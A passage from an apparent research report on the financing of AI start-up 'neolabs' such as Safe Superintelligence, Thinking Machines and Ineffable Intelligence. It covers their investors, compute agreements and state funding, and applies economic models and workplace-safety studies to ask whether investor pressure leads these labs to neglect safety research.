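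They also looked at the time between funding rounds and could not reproduce Gompers's finding that it is shorter in research-heavy industries, perhaps because their sample was smaller. They did find that investors gave previously successful founders longer before the next round. If the same holds for neolabs, their heavy research spending is a weak reason to expect short gaps, and a founder's reputation may allow more time between rounds.

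### What is public about neolab contracts

Neolabs and their investors usually announce the size of a funding round, often the valuation and the investors' names, and very little else. Reports describe the voting power of a few founders, notably Mira Murati at Thinking Machines, but none of the six companies has published its investors' vetoes, information rights, or rights to be repaid first. It is also not public whether any investor pays in instalments tied to research results. Such conditions are possible even in rounds this large, since OpenAI has accepted funding that depended on changing its legal structure.

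British companies file their articles of association on a public register, and American ones file a charter with a state, so outsiders may be able to read some of the rights attached to preferred shares. The model articles of the BVCA, Britain's venture capital trade body, include optional wording under which some board decisions need "Investor Director Consent". Passion Capital's *Articles Of Association* (2025), a British investor's standard document, also requires an investor director's approval for some matters. Ineffable Intelligence's investors could have similar rights. However, templates are only a starting point for negotiation, and David Silver had enough willing investors that he could have refused some of the terms.

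### What investors say they are buying

The fullest public account of what investors want comes from Radical Ventures, which has an interest in promoting the shares it holds. Two of its partners, Kotite and Rosenberg, introduced the firm's June 2026 report in *The Rise of NeoLabs*. Excluding the largest laboratories, the firm counts 13 AI model companies in North America and Europe that have raised a round of at least $1 billion since the start of 2025. Eight of them were neolabs.

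Radical Ventures describes a good, a middling and a bad outcome. In the good one, a laboratory follows Anthropic's path, raising tens of billions of dollars and building a lasting business. This requires a distinctive research idea, a product that sells, and money and compute that never run out. In the middling outcome, a larger company takes on the team and its technology. In the bad one, confidence and money run out before either happens, and the researchers leave for established companies that offer ten times the pay. The firm's list of key risks includes cheaper imitations, stronger rivals, the cost of compute, too few buyers and valuations that revenue never justifies, but not accidents or dangerous models.

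*The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze*, a post by Radical's senior director of talent, Likomanova, explains why the middling outcome may be good enough. It reports that a growing number of investors regard elite AI researchers as an asset class in their own right. Even if a neolab never sells much, its team will still be valuable to a large technology company, which limits investors' losses. The post also contrasts neolabs, which experiment "rapidly in stealth", with established laboratories, which face "growing safety and regulatory demands". Fewer safety demands might sound like an advantage to someone choosing where to work, but Likomanova also says that founders can build their own philosophy into a new company, including one that puts safety research first.

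Ineffable's investors describe their investment in similar terms. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain why Sequoia co-led the round. They call the bet "genuinely contrarian", accept that the timeline to superintelligence is uncertain, and mainly cite Silver's record at DeepMind. They don't discuss safety. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* calls the deal the "ultimate people bet" and says that the firm pressed Silver hard on governance, culture and long-term plans before investing. This is the clearest sign that an investor in any of the six start-ups raised such matters, but Index doesn't describe any resulting arrangement. Silver has promised to give away all the money he personally makes from the company, according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026). This removes one reason for him to hurry, but his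 investors have made no such promise.

Investors have less reason to insist on a date if the team can be sold, because they are then unlikely to lose their whole investment over a year's delay. Researchers who could easily find work elsewhere can also resist an unreasonable demand more safely than ordinary employees.

A likely sale could also increase the pressure. A buyer will pay more for a team that has just shown an impressive model, which gives founders and investors a reason to show one while buyers are interested. Safety work that a buyer cannot see, or already does in-house, would add little to the price. Radical also warns that the number of natural buyers is limited and shrinking, which may lead investors to push for a sale sooner.

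The effect probably depends on how much cash the start-up has left. An investor can wait if the start-up has a valuable team and enough cash for two years, but if it has only enough for six months, the investor may want to sell before the best researchers leave, because the company would be worth less to a buyer without them.

### Are investors betting against early superintelligence?

FutureSearch argues instead that anyone putting billions into a neolab must expect language models to stop improving, and superintelligence to be at least ten years away. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate AI research, so that each generation of AI helps build a better one. FutureSearch's work on the *AI 2027* forecast led it to expect superhuman AI around 2031. If the two companies succeed on anything like that schedule, it says, start-ups with a fraction of their money and compute will arrive too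 late to matter.

The argument relies on FutureSearch's forecasts for the six companies. FutureSearch (2026) counts a laboratory as having a frontier model once one of its models ranks in the top five on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which compares language models. A model that is unreleased or missing from the index counts if credible reporting and at least one independent expert place it level with the best. The ranges in brackets appear to run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which would mean the forecasters see about a one in ten chance of an earlier date and the same chance of a later one.

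| Laboratory | First frontier model | Compute at end of 2028, in gigawatts | Total raised by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) | 0.29 (0.06 to 1.09) | $12.5 billion ($8 billion to $34 billion) |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.6) | $7.6 billion ($3 billion to $18 billion) |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) | 0.9 (0.15 to 1.8) | $8.8 billion ($2 billion to $25 billion) |
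| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) | 0.16 (0.025 to 0.75) | $4.5 billion ($1.1 billion to $15 billion) |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) | 0.21 (0.01 to 1.15) | $6.5 billion ($0.8 billion to $30 billion) |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) | 0.028 (0.003 to 0.21) | $2.6 billion ($1 billion to $9 billion) |

Some investors do seem to hold the beliefs that FutureSearch attributes to them. Likomanova writes that the easy gains from making models bigger are arguably ending and that the next leap will need new designs. That is close to a bet that progress in today's language models will level off. The bet fits AMI Labs and Ineffable best, since their founders left large companies partly because they expected another method to prove better.

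But an investor can put money into a neolab while thinking that OpenAI or Anthropic will probably get there first. Suppose an investor buys shares in a laboratory valued at $5.1 billion, as Ineffable was, and gives it a 4% chance of reaching $400 billion. If later rounds halve the investor's percentage stake, each dollar invested is still worth about $1.57 on average. Ignoring the years of waiting, the investor would break even with a chance of about 2.6%. FutureSearch could fairly reply that the 4% consists mostly of futures in which the leaders stall. The investment would then depend on those futures, but the investor could still think them unlikely.

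FutureSearch's own ranges also allow for a neolab winning early. FutureSearch gives SSI about a 10% chance of having a frontier model by November 2027, and even its median date for SSI is 2031, around when it expects superhuman AI. Someone who believed in early superintelligence could buy SSI shares because of that chance. The argument is stronger for the three companies with median dates after 2035, although Discovery Loop may not need its own frontier model.

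An investor may also plan to sell before the result is known. Anyone who bought shares in Reflection AI in March 2025 and could sell some a year later would have made a large profit, whatever happens to AI in the 2030s. Nvidia earns money from the processors that neolabs use, so it does not need any particular laboratory to reach superintelligence.

These motives would put different pressures on the research. If investors really expected a ten-year wait, they should tolerate long projects and careful testing. Investors who hope to resell need something that raises the share price at the next round, perhaps within a year. The public statements are too vague to show which motive dominates, and a single round probably includes investors with each.

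### How compute agreements shape the research

A chip or cloud company can affect a start-up's research plan through what it supplies, without having to argue about the plan as an investor with a board seat can. Radical Ventures considers guaranteed compute over several years a tighter constraint on neolabs than money. When the supplier is also a shareholder, as Nvidia is at SSI, one negotiation can settle the funding, the type and number of processors, and the delivery date.

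Thinking Machines made such an agreement in March 2026, when Nvidia announced a multiyear partnership to deploy at least one gigawatt of its next processors, called Vera Rubin, for the start-up's model training and products. Companies measure the size of data centres by the electricity they use, and a gigawatt is enough for about 750,000 homes, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia, which had already invested in the start-up in 2025, also made a further "significant investment", and the two companies agreed to work on training systems designed for Nvidia's hardware. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advised Thinking Machines on both the partnership and the investment.

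Thinking Machines will find it harder to leave Nvidia later, because software written for one maker's processors usually takes time and money to move to another's. The delivery date suggests when the company's largest training runs can begin. The size matters most, because a gigawatt only makes sense for a company that means to train very large models. Thinking Machines could use some of that capacity for safety experiments it could not otherwise afford. But if it has to pay for all of it, it will struggle to justify half a year of small, careful studies that leave most of the processors idle.

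It is unclear how much compute Thinking Machines is obliged to buy. A binding purchase would require it to pay for a stated amount even if its plans changed, while an announced intention would let it buy less, or later. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reported that the start-up had "committed" to use a gigawatt, but Nvidia's announcement described the start in early 2027 as "targeted". Neither company has published a price, a minimum purchase or a penalty for cancelling. FutureSearch's forecasters evidently do not treat the full gigawatt as certain, since their median forecast is that Thinking Machines will have 0.9 gigawatts at the end of 2028, nearly two years after the target date for the first deployment.

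Thinking Machines' agreement with Google's cloud business looks firmer. Google Cloud (2026) announced in April that it had signed a contract to give the start-up more capacity for research and for training frontier models, including servers with Nvidia's GB300 processors. These processors were already available, and Thinking Machines had tested them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026), an unnamed source told TechCrunch that the deal was worth "single-digit billions" of dollars. If PixelMind AI's summary of TechCrunch's report, *Google Deepens Ties With Mira Murati's Thinking Machines in New Multi-Billion-Dollar Deal*, is correct, the start-up can still use other cloud companies. The contract's cancellation terms are not public, and even a signed contract may let the customer leave early, as Reflection's lease with SpaceX does.

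Thinking Machines has some income to put towards these bills. FutureSearch estimated in late November 2026 that the company was earning revenue at an annual rate of $150 million to $250 million. Even if the Google contract is worth only $1 billion, it equals at least four years of revenue at that rate, so the company would have to cover the gap with faster growth or more investment. FutureSearch also calls public reporting on the company's finances very poor, and could not establish whether an earlier round at a $50 billion valuation closed.

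Ineffable Intelligence chose its main supplier in June 2026, two months after announcing its seed round. Google Cloud (2026) called itself the start-up's "preferred cloud partner", while the trade publication Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* called Google the "exclusive infrastructure partner". Google's wording is probably more accurate because it is a party to the agreement, and "preferred" leaves Ineffable freer to buy elsewhere. Computer Weekly also reported that Ineffable would deploy one of the world's largest clusters of Vera Rubin processors. As with Thinking Machines and Nvidia, nobody has disclosed how much the start-up must buy under the signed agreement.

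Google and Nvidia are shareholders in Ineffable as well as suppliers. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, lists both among the investors in Ineffable's seed round. Google rents compute to Ineffable and Nvidia makes the processors that Google will rent out, so both benefit when Ineffable uses more compute, whether or not the research succeeds. Neither is known to have asked for a particular experiment or date, though they may not need to, given how much compute is involved.

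### The British government as an investor

Ineffable's seed round also included public money. The British Business Bank invested $20 million, which is less than 2% of the round and about 0.4% of the company at its $5.1 billion valuation. The government's Sovereign AI Fund invested an undisclosed amount. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* gives the fund's typical investment as £1 million to £10 million, with exceptions allowed.

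The fund's goals differ from those of a venture capital firm. Ministers judge it partly by how well it helps important AI companies grow and stay in Britain, according to a parliamentary answer of May 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). An independent committee makes most of the investment decisions. The fund can also offer help that private investors cannot. Sovereign AI says it helps start-ups, including Ineffable, with visas and access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers. For a laboratory with $1.1 billion, this help may be worth more than the government's money.

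Sovereign AI's published conditions for investment are light. The fund expects companies that receive investment to pass due diligence and obey all applicable laws, including British copyright law, according to its *Offer Beyond Investment*. In April 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the fund operates "on a commercial basis" within existing law (reprinted by Parallel Parliament). When members of the Lords debated the fund on 1 June, they asked about copyright, cloud providers and start-ups moving abroad, but not about safety testing, according to Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026).

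*State capital meets supercomputing*, an April commentary by the law firm Bristows, noted that national investment funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country, and that it was not yet clear what terms the government's Sovereign AI fund would seek. The fund's own *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) lists AI governance and safety among the fields it wants to back, but sets no safety requirement for companies in other fields. The government announced its stake in Ineffable without mentioning any right to test the company's systems or see its safety plans, though the fund may have negotiated such rights in private. The department behind the fund also runs the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, so it had the expertise to ask for both.

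## Why work that investors cannot measure may be neglected

Investors can judge a laboratory's capability from a demonstration or a ranking, but it is much harder for them to judge the quality of its safety research. Economists have long studied what happens when someone pays for work but can measure only part of it. The best-known paper on the problem, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), uses the example of a school that pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers may put more effort into the basic skills that the tests cover and less into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Critics of such schemes prefer a fixed salary, and the paper shows that they can be right even when the tests are perfectly accurate.

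### A founder with two tasks

A simple special case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits a neolab. A founder divides effort between capability, *a*, and safety, *s*. Investors reward each unit of capability with an amount *b*, for example by paying a higher share price at the next funding round. They pay nothing for safety because they cannot measure it. The founder still values each unit of safety at *m*, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus.

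The effort places a burden on the founder of (*a*² + *s*²)/2 + *t·a·s*, where *t* is a number between -1 and 1. Because of the squares, each further unit of effort adds more to the burden than the last. Work on one task makes the other harder if *t* is positive, perhaps because both need the same researchers, and easier if *t* is negative.

The founder chooses *a* and *s* to make the following as large as possible:

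*b·a* + *m·s* - (*a*² + *s*²)/2 - *t·a·s*

At the best choice, a little more of either kind of effort would add as much cost as benefit. For capability this means *b* = *a* + *t·s*, and for safety *m* = *s* + *t·a*. Replacing *a* in the second equation with *b* - *t·s* gives *m* = *s* + *t·b* - *t*²·*s*, and therefore:

*s* = (*m* - *t·b*) / (1 - *t*²)

The same steps give *a* = (*b* - *t·m*) / (1 - *t*²). The table shows the results for a founder with *m* = 1.

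| Reward for capability (*b*) | Safety effort if the tasks compete (*t* = 0.5) | Capability effort | Safety effort if they help each other (*t* = -0.5) | Capability effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.67 | 3.33 |

The numbers are only illustrative, and laboratories publish too little for outsiders to estimate *t*. But the example shows that safety effort can fall to zero even if the founder cares about safety as much as before. The same pressure for capability can increase safety work if the two tasks help each other, and the reward for capability makes no difference to safety if *t* is zero.

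A more committed founder resists the pressure better. When *t* is 0.5 and *b* is 2, a founder with *m* = 2 puts 1.33 units of effort into safety instead of none. But each further unit of reward for capability cancels half a unit of concern, so a founder whose company becomes very valuable needs to care more about safety to keep putting the same effort into it.

Investors who want safety can respond by rewarding capability less. Suppose a unit of either kind of effort is worth 2 to them and *t* is 0.5. If we ignore risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a best reward for capability of 2 - 0.5 × 2 = 1, compared with 2 if investors cared only about capability. The lower reward raises safety effort from zero to 0.67. But a neolab's early investors may be unable to lower the reward, because the next round's investors set the new share price. If those investors pay for capability alone, the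 founder still has a reason to pursue capability.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and the other tasks to someone on a fixed salary. A laboratory could similarly pay its safety researchers the same whether or not the next model arrives on time, and guarantee them a share of the compute. This protects the researchers' incentives, but the founder still decides how large the share is and whether to honour it when money runs short.

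### Do safety and capability compete?

People who disagree about whether commercial pressure harms safety often disagree about the sign of *t*. Safe Superintelligence claims that safety and capability can advance together, which suggests a negative *t*. Training on human feedback offers some precedent. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want, and it also made chatbots far more useful to customers.

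One reason to expect a positive *t* is that both kinds of research use the same processors. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. A laboratory without customers has to take it from capability research, unless it buys more. But impressive capability research may bring in the money to buy more, and the founder can then expand both.

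Whether safety work helps or hinders a company in delivering what its investors want probably depends on the kind of work. Research on making a model follow its developers' intentions may well improve the product. Testing for dangerous abilities takes staff and time without making the model much more useful. Delaying a launch conflicts most clearly with investors' goals because it postpones the result they want.

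Test scores suggest a similar division. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) it examined were closely correlated with general capability. As models became more capable, their scores for truthfulness and alignment tended to rise, while their scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the risk of helping with weapons tended to get worse. These are correlations, so they don't measure how much one kind of research takes away from the other.

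An investor who rewards a laboratory for better safety scores may pay for capability twice, because the laboratory could improve many of those scores just by building a more capable model. It is also hard to choose a single score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, notes that one test measures whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour, while another measures whether it will carry out harmful tasks itself. An apparent trade-off among seven models disappeared when the comparison included 18.

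Customers may reward some safety work even if investors do not. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. A travel agency, for instance, could lose money if its chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. The supplier therefore has a reason to invest in safety even if nobody blames it for the mistakes. It may still invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit.

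This is the best theoretical case that commercial pressure can help safety, but Tsoy limits it to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophes. The argument also requires paying customers, which Thinking Machines has and SSI does not. Even having customers may not be enough. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies' profit motives lead them to neglect research on the harms their released products cause.

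### Racing against other laboratories

The discussion so far has assumed that the founder has no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

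Unlike a single team with a common goal, each team also minds losing to the others. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, *e*, which ranges from zero, where a team does not care who wins, to one, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They then look for an equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its own level of safety.

If there are *n* teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*e·n*), up to a maximum of 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams would each choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. This happens because a team bears the risk of cutting safety only if it wins. More rivals make a team less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

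Reducing enmity to *e* = 0.5 lowers the risk to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. More information can increase the risk, which rises from 50% to about 67% in the original two-team example if the teams know their own capabilities or everyone's. Investors who demand frequent public demonstrations could therefore add to the risk, and SSI's secrecy could reduce it. Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because with more teams the winner is more likely to be capable enough to be careful.

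The result depends heavily on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that safety always subtracts from a team's score, which corresponds to a positive *t* in the two-task model. If safety work improved the score, competition would encourage it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result for rival economies on the same condition. If aligning AI slows the growth of its capability, competition drives alignment down to the minimum.

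The race model also gives a reason not to worry much about a neolab that is far behind. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety depends only on its lead over the second, so a start-up in tenth place does not affect it. FutureSearch's forecasts put most of the neolabs years from the frontier, so for now they probably add little to the pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic. The neolabs themselves may feel more pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links people's unsafe choices in a short, simplified race to their position in it. This link comes from analyses that were not planned in advance, and the unsafe choices put only the players themselves at risk.

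Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the value of slowing down for three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, the racing laboratories take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule on how much compute to put into capability research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. The 75% is a starting assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and a different figure would change the results.

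In Gan's model, the racing laboratories start out spending 5% of their compute on safety. Raising that to 25% at every laboratory, without a delay, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to only about 54%. The model therefore implies that a neolab that has a generous research budget but cannot wait can do less for safety than its spending suggests. In the model, a laboratory that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

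Competing companies might sometimes slow down voluntarily. In the two-company model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), companies that are level with each other both pause unless their AI is too far ahead of safety research, in which case they both race.

A start-up must also pay its bills while it waits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that start-ups can lose their investors' support if they don't grow as promised, so they feel pressure to survive as well as to win. An agreement among all laboratories to slow down would reduce the pressure to win, but a start-up with nine months of cash would still have only nine months to find more money.

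### Investors who tolerate failure

Investors do not have to punish every disappointing result. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asked how to pay someone to try a new method when a familiar one already works fairly well. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it does, the person learns that it is better than the old one and can keep using it. If it fails, they can return to the old one.

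Suppose there are two attempts, and the familiar method succeeds half the time. A success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of working to 90%. By Manso's formula, the new method is worth trying if its first attempt has at least a 36% chance of success. Someone who looked only at the first result would reject a new method with a 36% chance, because the familiar one has a 50% chance.

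Manso found that the best contract for encouraging this kind of exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. It also requires a long-term commitment, job security and prompt feedback. A laboratory experiment reported in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* supports part of this, as participants explored more when the payment scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success.

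Venture investors seem to differ in how much failure they will tolerate. Tian and Wang (2014) measured this tolerance by how long each investor had kept funding companies that eventually failed. Companies with more tolerant investors later produced more patents, and more influential ones. However, all the companies in the sample had gone public, which few neolabs may ever do.

Staged financing lets investors stop paying after a bad result. Manso concludes that the threat of ending a project discourages people from doing nothing but also encourages them to stay with familiar methods, and that either effect can be larger. The second effect is probably the greater concern for a famous researcher who already wants to work hard on an unusual idea.

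A patient investor could leave room for long-term safety research, which also fails often and may take years to pay off. But an investor can be patient about a new route to superintelligence without caring about safety. If the investor will eventually reward only capability, the founder may use the extra time to explore riskier ways of making the system more powerful. An investor's tolerance of failure therefore suggests that a laboratory has time for basic research, but it is weaker evidence that the laboratory will spend that time on safety.

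### Financial pressure and injuries at work

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. Gan and Tsoy have since each modelled parts of the problem, but neither included investors or measured what companies do. The closest measurements come from other industries, where accidents happen often enough for researchers to count them.

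In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injury rates at companies under different amounts of pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts. Their sample covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. They focused on companies that had met the forecasts exactly or beaten them by no more than two cents a share, because managers there were most likely to have strained to reach the target.

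Caskey and Ozel reported in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) that injury rates at these companies were about 12% higher than at the others. The extra injuries were associated with cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and with higher output per worker. The difference in injury rates was smaller where workers had strong unions, where injuries raised insurance costs more, and where companies relied on government contracts that a poor safety record could endanger.

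A neolab has no quarterly profits to forecast, but it may have promised investors a model by a certain date. The study suggests looking most closely at laboratories that only just meet their deadlines, and that outsiders can counter the pressure by making poor safety expensive. Reflection AI's agreements with American government departments could have that effect if the departments examine its safety record, but there is no public evidence that they do.

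Private ownership might also reduce the pressure. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2020 study in which workplace safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought listed companies. The companies no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts, and their new owners wanted a clean record to show when they sold. Neolabs are also private, and their investors also hope to sell, but a laboratory that has released nothing has no equivalent of a factory's injury record for buyers to check.

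A shortage of money puts a different kind of pressure on companies. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied 43,721 yearly workplace records from 2,251 listed American companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt relative to its assets rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies), its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Cohn and Wardlaw warn that this is not strong evidence that debt caused the injuries.

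They therefore looked at three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on foreign profits, the difficulty of replacing loans that fell due in the 2008 financial crisis, and swings in oil prices, which changed the cash available to oil companies' other businesses. They compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. All three comparisons linked more cash to fewer injuries, though the oil comparison included affected workplaces from only 19 companies.

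Cohn and Wardlaw's explanation fits start-ups well. The benefits of safety spending arrive slowly and are hard to demonstrate to investors, so a company short of cash may cut it even if it would eventually pay for itself. Most neolabs have little known debt, but they do run out of cash. The finding is therefore most relevant to a laboratory whose cash is nearly gone, and much less relevant to SSI, which has raised billions of dollars and has a small staff.

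Research on American metal mines suggests that a shortage of money is not the only reason companies neglect safety, so bigger funding rounds alone would not solve the problem. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries rose when metal prices went up, even though the mines were earning more. Each hour of production had become more valuable, so stopping for safety meant losing more revenue. When mines received extra cash without a higher price for their output, injuries fell.

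The mining result comes closest to separating the effect of money from the effect of the expectations attached to it. For a neolab, a large round with no demand for quick results would resemble the extra cash, while a rapid rise in the value placed on the next impressive model would resemble the higher metal price. A real funding round usually brings some of each. The comparison could be weaker because a mine can produce more within days, whereas a laboratory may have to wait months for processors or for a training run to finish.

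Financiers who gain control of a company can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety got worse after companies broke the terms of their loans and lenders gained more influence over them. Venture investors sometimes have similar powers if a company cannot repay them on demand. But lenders gain little from a company's success beyond repayment, so they have more reason than venture investors to cut long-term spending.

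### Drug approvals before deadlines

A deadline can affect safety even when nobody earns more by meeting it. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a 2020 working paper published in a journal in 2021, Cohen, Gurun and Li examined thousands of drug approvals in America, Europe and Asia since 1980. Regulators approved 18.6% of the drugs in December, more than twice the average for the other months. None of the regulators had a formal year-end quota, and Cohen and colleagues think that staff were trying to finish outstanding work before the year ended.

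Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. The researchers had such reports only for America and the European Union, and the American estimate was fairly uncertain. They found no sign that the December drugs were newer or harder to assess, or that companies timed their applications to get a hurried review.

Formal deadlines may have a similar effect. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that American regulators approved many drugs just before their official deadlines, and that these drugs were more likely than others to be withdrawn later or to need serious safety warnings. Other researchers have questioned how robust that finding is.

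The drug studies examined regulators, who do the checking. These regulators had neither investors nor a shortage of cash, so the studies provide little evidence about whether investors cause the rush. But they suggest that a laboratory's testers might be less careful just before a target date, even if the founders had set the date and no payment depended on it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a hurried decision is not always worse. If regulators are usually too cautious, patients may benefit from getting a useful drug sooner. The same could be true of a beneficial AI model.

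Cohen and colleagues suggest holding back drugs approved during a rush until regulators have reviewed them again. A neolab could similarly show investors a model on the promised date but release it only after a second round of tests. The wait would matter most for a model with open weights.

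## Safe Superintelligence and its promise to avoid commercial pressure

From the start, SSI's founders tried to protect the company from commercial pressure. In June 2024, Sutskever, Gross and Levy announced the company in a short statement on its website (Fortune, 2024). They promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, and called it their "entire product roadmap". They said SSI would treat safety and capability as technical problems to solve together, improving capability as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always remains ahead". Product cycles would not distract the staff, and the business model would leave safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

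This plan removes the pressure from customers. A company that sells nothing has no launch dates to meet, no complaints to answer and no customers who can threaten to switch to a rival's model. But SSI still depends on investors, and its founders never explained its business model. They wrote only that their investors were "aligned" with the goal. Sequoia Capital, which invested in 2024, repeats the one-product mission on its page about SSI, which is at least a public endorsement, but does not mention how long it is prepared to wait.

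The founders also left open how they would know whether safety was ahead and who would stop the work if safety fell behind. That is a serious gap in a plan that calls for maximum speed. In the two-task model, they were betting that safety and capability help each other, and if they are wrong, the two parts of their promise conflict.

Sutskever worked on AI safety before he had investors to persuade. At OpenAI he headed the now-defunct Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). There is therefore clearer evidence of his interest in safety than of what his company does about it.

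### Three funding rounds and several totals

FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists three funding rounds:

| Date | New money | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, reported but not confirmed | Not disclosed |

SSI's share price rose about sixfold between the first two rounds, although the company published nothing in those seven months. If both valuations include the new money and SSI sold no other shares, the investors in these rounds together owned about a quarter of the company. Nvidia would have received about 13.5% for $5 billion if it paid the second-round price. Founders and staff could then still hold close to two-thirds of the shares, which would normally be enough to outvote the investors, but SSI has not published its voting rights.

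The most likely of the competing totals is $8 billion. Sutskever said in November 2025 that SSI had raised $3 billion, which matches the first two rounds, and Nvidia's reported $5 billion makes up the rest. Bloomberg described the deal only as worth "multiple billions", according to SiliconANGLE.

On the day of the deal, SiliconANGLE cited PitchBook's figure of just over $7 billion for SSI's total funding, without making clear whether it included Nvidia's money. If the figure excludes Nvidia, SSI must have raised another $4 billion between November 2025 and July 2026 without anyone reporting it, which is possible for such a secretive company but unlikely. If the figure includes Nvidia, Nvidia probably paid nearer $4 billion than $5 billion. If the $7 billion in Globes includes about $5 billion from Nvidia, only $2 billion is left for the two earlier rounds, which raised $3 billion.

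Company-profile websites are less reliable. FutureSearch found that their funding totals for SSI ranged from $3 billion to an invented $14.1 billion, and that one page listed $1.2 million of revenue for the company.

### Meta's offer and Daniel Gross's departure

Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, while SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation, but Sutskever refused. The offer first appeared in a news report, and Sutskever later confirmed it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

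When Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory, Sutskever took over his job and Levy became president. Patel suggested that a co-founder would be unlikely to leave a company that was making breakthroughs. Sutskever, giving his side of the departure, replied that Gross had "in some sense said yes" to Meta, had gained a lot of "near-term liquidity" (wealth he could soon spend, unlike shares in a private company) and was the only person from SSI to go there.

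The refusal is good evidence that SSI can turn down money. If Meta had paid $32 billion, those who invested in September 2024 would have made about six times their money in less than a year. No investor is known to have objected when Sutskever said no. However, investors who expected SSI to be worth far more later would also have wanted him to refuse, whatever they thought about safety. Gross's decision also shows a limit of the founders' plan, because companies with products can still make offers to SSI's researchers even if SSI has none.

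### Why having no products leaves more compute for research

Patel's interview with Sutskever, published on 25 November 2025, is the fullest public account of SSI's plans. Patel asked how a company with 50 ideas could find the good one without the compute of a larger laboratory. Sutskever answered that the gap was smaller than the difference in total funding. He said that larger companies spend much of their money on inference, or running finished models for customers. They also need salespeople and engineers to support their products, and some of their researchers work on product features, while SSI can spend nearly all its money on research.

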